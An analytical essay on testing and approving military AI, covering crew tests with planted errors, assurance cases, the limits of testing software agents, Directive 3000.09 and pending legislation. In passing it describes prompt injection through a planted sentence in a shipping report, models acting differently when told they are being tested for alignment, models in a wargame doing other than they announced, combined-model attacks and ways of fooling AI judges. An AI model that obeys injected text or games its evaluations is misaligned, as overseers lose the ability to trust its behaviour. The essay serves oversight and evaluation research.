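More accurate software makes the test harder to run. If the software errs once in 1,000 labels, a crew at the same pace would need almost 17 hours to see one error. Testers will probably plant errors more often than that, but people check an unreliable aid more carefully than a reliable one, so the measured catch rate will be too high. One compromise is to give some crews frequent errors and others very rare ones, and see how quickly the catch rate falls as errors become rarer.

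Simulation can generate the aircraft for a real crew at a real console, and under the manual, programmes should plan simulations for rare and dangerous conditions. But simulated people can't yet replace scarce crews. Helmer considers effective modelling of these human-machine systems very desirable but not currently achievable in any validated form.

### The assurance case

Evidence from thirty crews and a set of recordings isn't enough to show that a system is fit for use. Someone also has to explain why results from an exercise should hold where the force will fight. Engineers can do this in an assurance case, a written argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them.

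For the aircraft-identification system, the main claim might be that, in a named stretch of airspace, with trained crews and at most one label a minute, no more than 1 in 1,000 hostile labels leads to a launch at a harmless aircraft. Three smaller claims could support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence is relevant | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 100 hostile labels is wrong | A test on recordings the developer never saw | The recordings come from the same airspace | More civilian traffic, or a retrained model |
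| Crews reject at least 90% of wrong labels in time | 30 ordinary crews each caught a planted error | Testers copied the software's real mistakes | Real errors that are harder to spot, or longer watches |
| Crews know when the friend-or-foe system has failed | Testers disabled it without notice, and every crew responded | The faults match those in maintenance records | A fault that the display doesn't detect |

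The argument multiplies the two rates, 1 per cent and 10 per cent, to get 0.1 per cent. The third claim covers a failure that could otherwise make both rates wrong. If each rate has 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that both hold may be only 90 per cent, and the argument should include that lower figure.

A reviewer can see what depends on what, which a stack of test reports does not show. The weakest point in this example is probably the assumption that the planted errors resemble the real ones, and a reviewer who doubts it knows which test to repeat. When engineers retrain the model, the evidence for the first claim goes out of date, and the evidence for the second may too, because the new model may make different mistakes. If a software agent keeps changing after its test, much of the evidence could continually go out of date.

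An assurance case can also mislead, because the people who write it usually want approval and so have a reason to choose favourable evidence and leave out doubts. A force would do well to have an independent team challenge the argument. Under the Pentagon's guidance, testers use integration results to build and maintain the case. They include in it how tasks are divided between people and machine, and use it to limit the failure modes they have to test.

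### Established practice and guidance on paper

Testing equipment with representative users in realistic conditions is established practice. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023), for example, requires both in operational tests of cybersecurity. The Air Force has long assessed pilots and aircraft together, and its tests of Auto GCAS show that it can carefully compare an automatic system with human behaviour. The statistical methods for interpreting tests with zero failures are old and uncontroversial.

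Since December 2024, the manual has required test agencies to evaluate whether users recognise an AI system's unexpected behaviour. It is unclear how well the agencies do this, because no public test report seems to give a catch rate for a fielded system. The Pentagon has also cut the office that oversees operational testing. The 13 concepts, the warning against golden crews and the use of assurance cases are still guidance, which a programme under pressure can treat as optional.

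The most informative test would plant realistic errors and publish a pass mark beforehand, but the guidance includes only parts of this practice. Such a test needs no scientific breakthrough, and running it with 30 crews would take about 50 hours at the console. Getting the crews may be the hardest part, because even Gettysburg's exercise with its strike group lasted only two days.

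## Why tests of software agents prove less

A test with thirty crews and planted errors is informative only if those crews later use the same software. For a program that labels aircraft, engineers can confirm this from the version number. A software agent may behave differently in June than it did in its March test, under the same version number, because it has gathered information and kept notes since then. This matters for the Pentagon's Agent Network, which comes with a public promise of "rigorous testing".

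In August 2026 Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods can support such promises. They screened 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices, such as metrics, protocols and required procedures. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and compared them with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and delegation. They also interviewed about a dozen testers, procurement specialists and policy experts, chosen through personal contacts.

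The paper concludes that agents weaken all eight assumptions. An accurate test result can still be poor evidence about the agent in service, because the weak point is the part of the assurance case that connects the two. But the paper infers this from descriptions of agents and methods, without testing any agent. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems.

### Eight assumptions

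| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes, so one sample can represent many cases | It makes up new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers can list the inputs in advance | It picks its own sources |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases stay the same | It gains new tools and helper agents in service |
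| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory links the trials |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while its version number does not |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | It reorders its priorities |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole system as it did alone | Its input is now whatever another agent writes |
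| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | It works too fast, or changes too much, for the operator to follow |

Specifiability fails, for example, when an agent that assigns units proposes two moves: sending a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and removing the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples one case from that class may try only the harmless one.

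The problem with stability arises, for example, when an agent that coordinates several levels of command reorders priorities. It may have done so because new intelligence arrived or because it misread the commander's intent. The output looks the same either way, and lower headquarters start acting on it.

Composability fails when agents that work well separately do not work well together. For example, three helper agents might plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance for one operation. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different positions or timings for the same forces. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the conflict. Staff officers doing the same work would have had to talk to each other, and might have noticed it.

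Supervisability fails when an officer approves an agent's recommendations out of routine. A high approval rate, like Gospel's match rate, doesn't show whether the officer is still checking. Richard and colleagues therefore want forces to record what operators reject and why.

### One agent and one port

This invented example combines two of the study's scenarios to show how these problems build up. A headquarters has tested and approved a planning agent. The commander asks the agent for ways to secure a port within five days.

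The agent first chooses what to read. In testing, it read weather reports when the testers simulated a storm and allied shipping reports when they did not. If its plans were worse in the storm, the testers can't tell whether the storm made planning harder or the agent chose poorer sources. In service, it will also find documents that no tester has seen. Language models sometimes obey instructions hidden in the text they retrieve, so an enemy who inserts one sentence into a shipping report might be able to change the plan. Checking the file's format wouldn't reveal the inserted sentence.

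During the first watch, the agent infers from a blurred photograph that a bridge on the coast road is down, and stores this in its memory. The next watch receives "bridge down" as if someone had seen it. Nobody orders a new test, because the software version hasn't changed. The headquarters could freeze the agent's memory so that it stays as it was when tested, but then the agent couldn't carry a plan from one day to the next, which is a large part of its value.

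The agent then delegates to three helper agents. One routes the supply trucks around the bridge, another removes the bridge from its list of crossings to defend, and the third cancels a reconnaissance flight over it. The commander sees three parts of a plan that are consistent about the bridge, but all three rely on one photograph. Richard and colleagues warn that an error can seem more authoritative with each agent that relays it.

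Longer tasks add to the difficulty. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right and any wrong step ruins the plan, a 50-step plan succeeds only about 61 per cent of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

An agent's memory also complicates testing. If testers erase it before every trial, the trials don't influence each other, but no headquarters will use the agent in that state. If they let memory build up, each trial influences the next, and 3,000 trials may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones, as with trials from a small number of crews.

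### What experiments with language models have measured

Experiments on the language models inside such agents provide some quantitative evidence. Most test a model's answer to a single prompt, without an agent's tools and long memory, so they leave out some of the problems above.

The test closest to staff work is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on mission analysis. In this step, a staff reads its orders and intelligence and defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements for judging the resulting briefs. The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the models, briefs included 58 per cent of the points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those that the model had to infer.

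About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. These are hard for a supervising officer to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. In one of three briefs on the same crisis, Claude Opus 5 named all seven governments that had offered help. In another, it wrote only "willing regional partners", although it cited the relevant paragraph three times and an officer who checked those citations would have found them correct.

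A 3,000-word limit explains some of the omissions. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, but its briefs became three times as long. A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs in mid-sentence without explanation.

Behaviour can also change sharply with the situation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have called it cautious, and two of its opponents in the simulation misjudged it in much the same way. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios and there were few games, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

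In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. If a model used as a planning aid behaved the same way, it might never include a concession among the options it gives a commander. About 30 per cent of the time, the models did something other than what they had announced. However, the game let them bluff their opponents, so this is weak evidence that an agent would mislead its own operator.

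Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional country on a nuclear strike against an opponent that could not retaliate. In a scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the strike in 12 of 30 identical runs in English and none of 30 in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent. The prompt was deliberately amoral and described the task as a game, so these rates don't predict real advice. But they show that an instruction about which language to write the analysis in, which a headquarters might add without expecting it to affect the advice, can more than double the rate of a drastic recommendation.

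A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, with ten repetitions. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The factor with the largest effect on the ratings also changed, from the chance of success for 17 of the models without the sentence to civilian deaths for 12 with it. This happened mostly because success and public support had less effect, and it is uncertain whether the effect of civilian deaths increased overall.

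A sensible tester would not put that sentence in a military exercise, but the exercise may still contain subtler signs that it isn't real. Chupilkin did not measure how models respond to those signs.

A small number of runs also limits what a test can show. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which partly repeats an earlier wargame with eight simulated nations, ran each simulation ten times. If a behaviour never appears in ten independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

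### Staff officers also vary, forget and misread

It may seem unfair to require a software agent to produce the same plan twice when nobody requires this of an officer. Armed forces have always relied on planners who give different answers on different days, forget what the last watch told them and misunderstand their commander.

Some evidence supports the objection. When four qualified military planners graded the same briefs for Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Staffs writing their own briefs might differ even more. In the US Air Force's DASH trials, officers also produced workable plans less often than the best software did. It is unknown whether a human staff would score higher than 62 per cent on the mission-analysis test, because the researchers didn't commission any human briefs,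 which take a planning team a week or more to produce.

Armed forces know a good deal about when people tend to make mistakes, such as during a long quiet watch or when a crew expects an attack, so commanders can shorten a watch or ask a fresh officer to read the plan. No comparable list of risky conditions exists for agents. An instruction to write the analysis in English might make an agent more than twice as likely to recommend a nuclear strike, but it probably wouldn't affect an officer that way.

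Officers' mistakes are also less likely to coincide than those of copies of one software agent. If five staffs each had an independent 20 per cent chance of missing an important task, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 times. Five copies of an agent with the same blind spot could all miss it every time. Real staffs share doctrine and training, so their mistakes aren't fully independent, but Richard and colleagues consider shared failure among agents serious enough to recommend buying agents built on different models.

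Testers can, however, erase an agent's memory, give it the same task a thousand times and log every step, which they can't do with an officer. An agent's error patterns could eventually become better known than a person's, provided the agent stays the same for long enough.

### Narrower claims that tests could still support

Richard and colleagues think that agents can be tested. They replace broad claims, such as "this agent plans well", with ten narrower ones that better methods might support. Four of these are especially useful for the agent planning the port operation.

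The force could limit its claim to a bounded mission, in which the agent drafts supply plans for one headquarters, in one area, from listed sources. Developers of self-driving cars similarly state the roads, speeds and weather in which a car should work, then test within those limits. Wartime conditions are harder to describe in advance than driving conditions, and an enemy has strong reason to push the agent outside its limits.

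Reviewers would check that the whole sequence of steps was correct by reading the log as well as the final plan. They would fail the port plan because the agent treated a guess about the bridge as an observation, even if the trucks arrived on time. They would also check whether the agent used the wrong tool, took steps in the wrong order or did something that nobody can undo.

Expert review of thousands of logs is expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. In the first set of agent logs that experts graded to check AI judges against, no judge did well on every type of task. Other researchers found that rewording the grading instructions changed the verdicts even when the meaning stayed the same. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence what the agent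 writes might exploit this. Richard and colleagues would use AI judges to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

The mission-analysis test also used an AI judge, which agreed with the majority of the planners on 78 per cent of verdicts, about as often as the planners agreed with one another. On the most damaging kind of mistake, it agreed with the majority only 64 per cent of the time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had judges from two other companies grade the briefs, and the ranking of the models hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single verdict.

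A run-time monitor can check each action when the agent tries to use a tool, and could block any order to a unit if the order lacks a recorded approval. But the rule has to be precise enough for a program to check, and "Secure the port at acceptable risk" is too vague.

Testers measure variation between runs by repeating one task with the same model, tools and starting memory, and recording how much the plans differ. Once the agent is in service, a force can watch for behaviour outside that range. It could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, give the copy and the agent in service the same live inputs, and compare their behaviour. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour may miss a slow decline, so it needs a fixed reference.

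To check some of the other claims, which concern finding and repairing errors, testers could plant a false report that the bridge is down and trace how far it spreads. Once someone learns that the bridge is standing, the correction has to reach every helper agent that copied the error, and in present designs it often doesn't.

Groups of agents need their own tests. The study cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. It also cites a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported improvements were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

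Many of these methods exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in a command post. Some of the evidence can come only from operational use, so the study proposes that test results expire under stated conditions and that a named authority be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

### The assumption the study did not assess

None of the ten claims covers supervisability. Richard and colleagues reviewed research on the limits of human supervision, but they did not assess whether any method could show that an operator can control an agent. Supervisability is a property of the operator and the system together, so the evidence has to come from experiments on people, and their review did not cover methods for such experiments. They collected practices on human-machine teaming, but these did not provide the missing criteria for adequate awareness, time and workload.

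The other reason is that how well officers can supervise an agent depends on its behaviour staying stable. To judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much, we need to know how often the agent is right, and that figure is of little use if it keeps changing. Suppose testers plant wrong distances in the agent's plans in March, and officers catch 80 per cent of them. By June, most of the agent's errors come from old notes that look like confirmed facts. The officers may catch far fewer of these errors, but the force's records would still show a catch rate of 80 per cent.

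## Who approves these systems, and on what evidence

Three senior officials decide whether the evidence about the most autonomous American weapons is good enough to put them into service. These officials don't review most human-supervised AI, because having an operator often exempts a system.

### Two reviews for autonomous weapons

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A prototype in operational use counts as fielded, so it also needs the second approval.

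Before development, the officials mostly check the design and the plans for testing it. Before fielding, they must verify that the system's capabilities, displays, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. They also check that the display is readily understandable to trained operators and gives clear feedback on the system's status, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers must have reviewed the weapon, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the system's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

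"Demonstrated" implies evidence, but the directive doesn't specify what kind or how much. The officials could require tests with thirty ordinary crews and planted errors, or they could accept a demonstration by one practised crew operating the system correctly. The directive's goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, but it gives no number for an acceptable level.

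The directive is also less exact about AI than about other parts of a weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements. For the AI, the under secretary works with the chief AI officer on testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be "governable". Someone still has to make "governable" as measurable as whether a missile lands within five metres of its aim point, for example by setting a minimum catch rate.

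The military services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment, which is easier to establish than whether they actually do. Gettysburg was certified before it deployed, which shows how little such a finding can guarantee.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data counts as a substantial difference. The service must still test later changes to check that critical safety features haven't deteriorated, but a crew's knowledge of the old model's mistakes may not count as a safety feature. Retraining could therefore lower the share of the model's mistakes that the crew catches without prompting anyone to measure it again.

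The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

### Why the watch officer's system is exempt

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including most forms of the watch officer's air-defence system:

| How the system operates | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| The officer selects each target | No, because the weapon is semi-autonomous |
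| The system fires unless the officer stops it, to defend a base or ship with people in it against a sudden or mass attack | No, because the directive exempts supervised local defence |
| The system fires unless the officer stops it, on patrol far from anything it is defending | Yes |
| The system fires with nobody supervising | Yes, if it uses lethal force |

The exemption for local defence covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, though an aircraft with a pilot inside presumably counts as equipment. Patriot and Aegis seem to qualify in their usual roles. Exempting such systems is reasonable because they have to work fast and the services have long experience with them, but their crews have also shot down an airliner, a Tornado and two Navy jets.

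An exempt weapon must still go through realistic testing and allow appropriate human judgment, and its programme must document why it is exempt, but the three officials don't have to review the evidence. Having an operator therefore reduces the scrutiny a weapon receives, even though the directive doesn't require anyone to measure how much protection the operator provides.

### Software that isn't a weapon

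The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Suppose headquarters software wrongly lists a clinic as a command post, a staff officer approves the list, and an aircraft bombs the coordinates. The directive doesn't require senior review of the bomb, because a person selected its target, or of the software, because it isn't a weapon. Both can therefore comply with the directive even though the software's error led to the strike on the clinic.

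If the Pentagon treated the whole chain as a weapon, as CSIS proposes, this gap would close. The Pentagon would then have to decide where the chain starts. Software that ranks targets would surely be part of it, but a map database or a program that translates intercepted phone calls might be too. A review that covered everything would probably be too broad to examine any part closely.

The ordinary rules for buying software still apply to such programs. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* follows a hypothetical targeting program through the planning phase of these rules, when a team writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support. On a scale of explicit, partial or absent, the paper rates the guidance on testing as explicit, but only if the team finds and uses supplementary advice from the chief AI officer's staff. It rates the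 guidance on data, traceability, maintenance and human oversight as partial.

For human oversight, "partial" means that the Pentagon's principles don't appear in the documents a programme must write, the reviews it must pass or the criteria for passing them. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone would object if a team added a crew test with planted errors to its test strategy, but a team that left the test out would probably get through planning too.

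The study compared the targeting program with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights, and found the same rules generally adequate for the flight planner's data, testing and security. That suggests the gaps are related to AI, not just to the usual vagueness of procurement rules. The evidence is limited because one analyst made all the ratings, from documents collected in November 2025, and the study did not involve a real programme.

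The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six tenets for responsible AI. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly excuse this. The Pentagon unit that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February.

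### The rewrite due in September

*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, which set the 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09, also ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but no new text seems to be public as of early December, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the requirement for human judgment has changed. The Pentagon may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the April targeting doctrine that NDTV described.

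The memorandum orders agencies to make AI systems reliable, steerable and controllable, and calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security. But it also gives them 120 days to change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. The test range would help with crew tests if it had crews, consoles and planted errors as well as computers.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

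The Pentagon's public account of the existing directive is also inaccurate. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department statement claiming that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive has a category for weapons that can act without an operator. The statement adds that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. That is a reasonable legal position, but it makes operators responsible for errors that nobody has shown they can catch.

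### The Senate's rules for the 2027 defence act

Congress could settle some of this by law. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an engagement, and take manual control if the system fails. The system would have to give operators adequate data for monitoring and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and require the Pentagon to assess whether AI is eroding essential military skills, the danger Bainbridge identified in 1983.

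The most useful provision may be a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Nobody knows what share of Patriot's wrong labels crews caught, partly because nobody counted the ones they rejected. If "near miss" included those labels, the repository and the target-selection records could together be used to calculate that share, once someone had checked which labels were wrong. But crews will report few near misses if they expect a reprimand for each one.

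The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Coons and Reed (2026), though the two texts may differ in detail. The senators try to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by proposing two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure poses little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk is moderate to high. These are levels of danger, so an officer who learned that a weapon was at Level 2 would still not know how much judgment to exercise or how much time to take.

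The bill would extend reviews from autonomous weapons to "artificial intelligence capabilities", which could include target-list software. But its exceptions include "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", the same phrase that keeps such software out of the directive. Lawyers could read the bill as either covering or exempting this software, and programme managers short of time would presumably treat it as exempt.

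The bill would also exempt supervised defences against sudden or mass attacks, whether or not they protect a place or vehicle with people in it, which the directive makes a condition. Under the directive, exempt weapons must still meet its standards for testing and human judgment. The bill would not apply its own versions of those standards to exempt weapons, so the requirements for these weapons would depend on the directive, which the Pentagon is rewriting.

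A verification would last three years and also cover "substantially similar" variants. If engineers retrained a model every three months, one verification could cover a dozen versions. The bill requires appropriate testing of later changes. That testing might reveal a serious decline, but it would have to include crews to detect a fall in the catch rate.

One of the exceptions could produce better evidence on supervision than anything now public. It would let the defense secretary use a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if a review found it safer and more reliable for its task than the verified alternatives with continuous human supervision. To make that comparison properly, the Pentagon would have to measure how well supervised systems perform with real operators. The comparison would be misleading if the Pentagon tested the unsupervised weapon on easy cases. The secretary would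 also have to notify the congressional defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days.

Liang reported in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law. The House committee's less detailed version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it much more discretion. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about support in the act for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. It is unclear whether the rules on supervision and incident reporting have survived the negotiations.

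### Fewer testers and shared test results

The Senate text would make the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. Under the present directive, the director's office already sets standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of the largest weapons programmes. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, as Liang notes. Congress may refuse the cut, but if it accepts both the cut and the new duties, the office will have to check more systems with a third of the money and will probably rely more on tests that the services and contractors run themselves.

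The Pentagon is also trying to avoid repeating tests. On September 28 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals of counter-drone systems. When another service, command or agency has already cleared a component, configuration or use, or has produced a relevant test result, approval authorities must use its documentation to act faster for commanders who face the same threat, according to ExecutiveGov. Services may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should take about 10 days. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

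Much of this is sensible. If the Army has established that a jammer works at a certain range, the Navy learns little by repeating the test, and the repetition delays protection for bases that drones are already flying over. In March the task force that coordinates counter-drone work adopted standard testing guidelines, which make it easier for one service to use another's results. The memo also states that delivering equipment is a success only if trained people can use it lawfully and safely.

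Results about people are harder to transfer. Suppose that at a remote base 1 per cent of a system's "hostile" alerts concern harmless aircraft, and crews catch 90 per cent of those errors. One alert in 1,000 then leads to an attack on a harmless aircraft. At a base that faces the same drones but sits beside a busy airport, 10 per cent of the alerts might be wrong. Even if crews there caught the same share of errors, one alert in 100 would lead to such an attack, so the test result from the remote base would understate the risk tenfold. If officials noticed the difference in air traffic, they could treat it as a "material change", and the memo's safety rule would then allow a new review.

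The memo also gives officials a reason to approve requests, because they must justify each refusal but not each approval. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, and if an authority hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the November 5 version tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The correction mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews.

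However, officials who are blamed only for accidents have the opposite bias, and a base without defences can also lose people. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's release, says the memo does not change the rules on using counter-drone systems or authorise compromising public safety.

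The officials involved may change as well. The Pentagon wants Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 and is asking Congress to give the command purchasing powers. If Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is to build up unmanned forces rapidly, so it would be better if someone outside the command judged the crew tests.

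### What certification demands elsewhere

Engineers in other fields have long certified dangerous machines against written standards. The directive already requires one, MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 system-safety standard. Military airworthiness authorities use others, such as the American handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. In civil aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning, and the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard.

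| Standard | Evidence it demands | Can a learned component satisfy it? | Does it require a catch rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | A list of hazards, the risk of each, the steps taken to reduce it, and an official's acceptance of what remains | Partly, since engineers can test its behaviour but can't inspect it like ordinary code | No |
| Military airworthiness | Analysis, inspection and tests showing that an aircraft can fly safely within stated limits | More easily if a verified monitor can override it | No, and choosing the right target is a separate matter |
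| JSP 936 | Assessment of risks, named people responsible, and assurance throughout the system's life | Yes, the directive is written for AI | No, though one would be good evidence |
| EASA guidance and the SAE–EUROCAE work | Stated operating conditions, suitable training data, and proof that the trained model performs within those conditions | Yes, mainly if the model stops learning before use | No, though EASA's guidance covers how people work with the AI |

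Under MIL-STD-882E, having an operator can make software easier to certify. The probability that software will fail is difficult to estimate, so engineers rate how much control the software has and how bad an accident could be. If the software could cause deaths and nobody could intervene in time, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the software only gives an operator information for a decision, its rating can be lower, and they may not have to analyse the detailed design or the code. The developer can get this lower rating without measuring how often the operator catches the software's errors.

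Another part of the same standard, however, ranks ways of reducing a risk, starting with a design that removes the hazard and putting procedures and training near the bottom, below safety devices and warnings. An engineer following that ranking would choose a run-time monitor over a watch officer's vigilance if the monitor could do the job.

In ordinary aviation software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test of that code. They can't trace requirements to lines of code in a learned component such as a neural network, because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers produced by training. No line of code means "this aircraft is hostile". EASA's approach is to examine the data and the training process as well as the finished model. This could suit an aircraft-identification program that stays fixed between updates, but would be a poor fit for a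 software agent that changes its own memory every day. A military authority would have to choose to adopt the approach, since EASA doesn't regulate military aircraft.

Even civil aviation rarely puts a number on how reliably crews respond. Its safety guidance treats numerical estimates of crew error as infeasible, and lets designers assume that a crew will respond correctly if the warning is clear and the response requires no exceptional skill. That works fairly well for an engine fire, because a warning light alerts the pilots and they have practised the response. But the watch officer gets no warning when the software confidently mislabels an airliner. A military standard that borrowed aviation's assumption would therefore ignore the main problem, which is that the officer has to notice the error without a warning.

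### Certification before the contract

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that military AI should pass certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A supplier would have to show that its system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also deliver a "model card" listing the model's training data, where testers have validated it, its known failures, and inappropriate uses. The group argues that choices made before fielding largely determine whether oversight can work, so operators and trainers can do little to repair a bad design.

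That agrees with Ding's complaint about military contracts, and part of it is already federal policy. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that the White House budget office tells agencies to test proposed AI before awarding a contract, using data that the vendor can't access. This policy may not apply to weapons software.

The human part is difficult to certify this early because the crews, display and procedures may not exist yet. A supplier can report that its model confuses two kinds of aircraft in heavy rain, but not how often a trained crew at a future console will notice the mistake. The model card would still help, because testers could use its list of known failures to choose which errors to plant in later crew tests. Final certification would then require a crew test before the system is fielded.

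The same paper proposes a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. The paper cites research suggesting that people understand almost nothing of a situation in less than three seconds and gain little more after about seven. But part of that research is a laboratory study of car drivers, and a driver can see the danger directly. The watch officer's invented check took 50 seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so a five-second rule would have made no difference. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the minimum doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight, but a force could easily come to treat it as enough.

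The case against certification before award rests mainly on speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memos the Pentagon issued in January, which set an "AI-first" agenda at "wartime speed". Americans for Responsible Innovation fairly summarizes the military reasoning that AI can sort more data than any staff could read, that a side that decides faster has an advantage, and that a machine that can act alone keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link. On this view, a force that waits for perfect evidence before using AI will lose people to an enemy that uses it sooner.

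Certification can also be too slow to be useful. If it takes six months and the supplier replaces the model every three months, each certificate will apply to a model that is no longer in use. Small companies with good products may be unable to pay for months of testing before they have a contract.

These objections are strong against a long process before award, but much weaker against a short crew test before fielding. To use invented numbers, if a counter-drone system would prevent one damaging attack a month and testing its crews takes two weeks, the delay would let through about half an attack on average. If the test has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise bring down a friendly helicopter, it is worth running as long as losing the helicopter is more than five times as bad as the attack. A commander under nightly bombardment might reasonably decide against the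 test, and the deputy secretary's waiver exists for cases like that.

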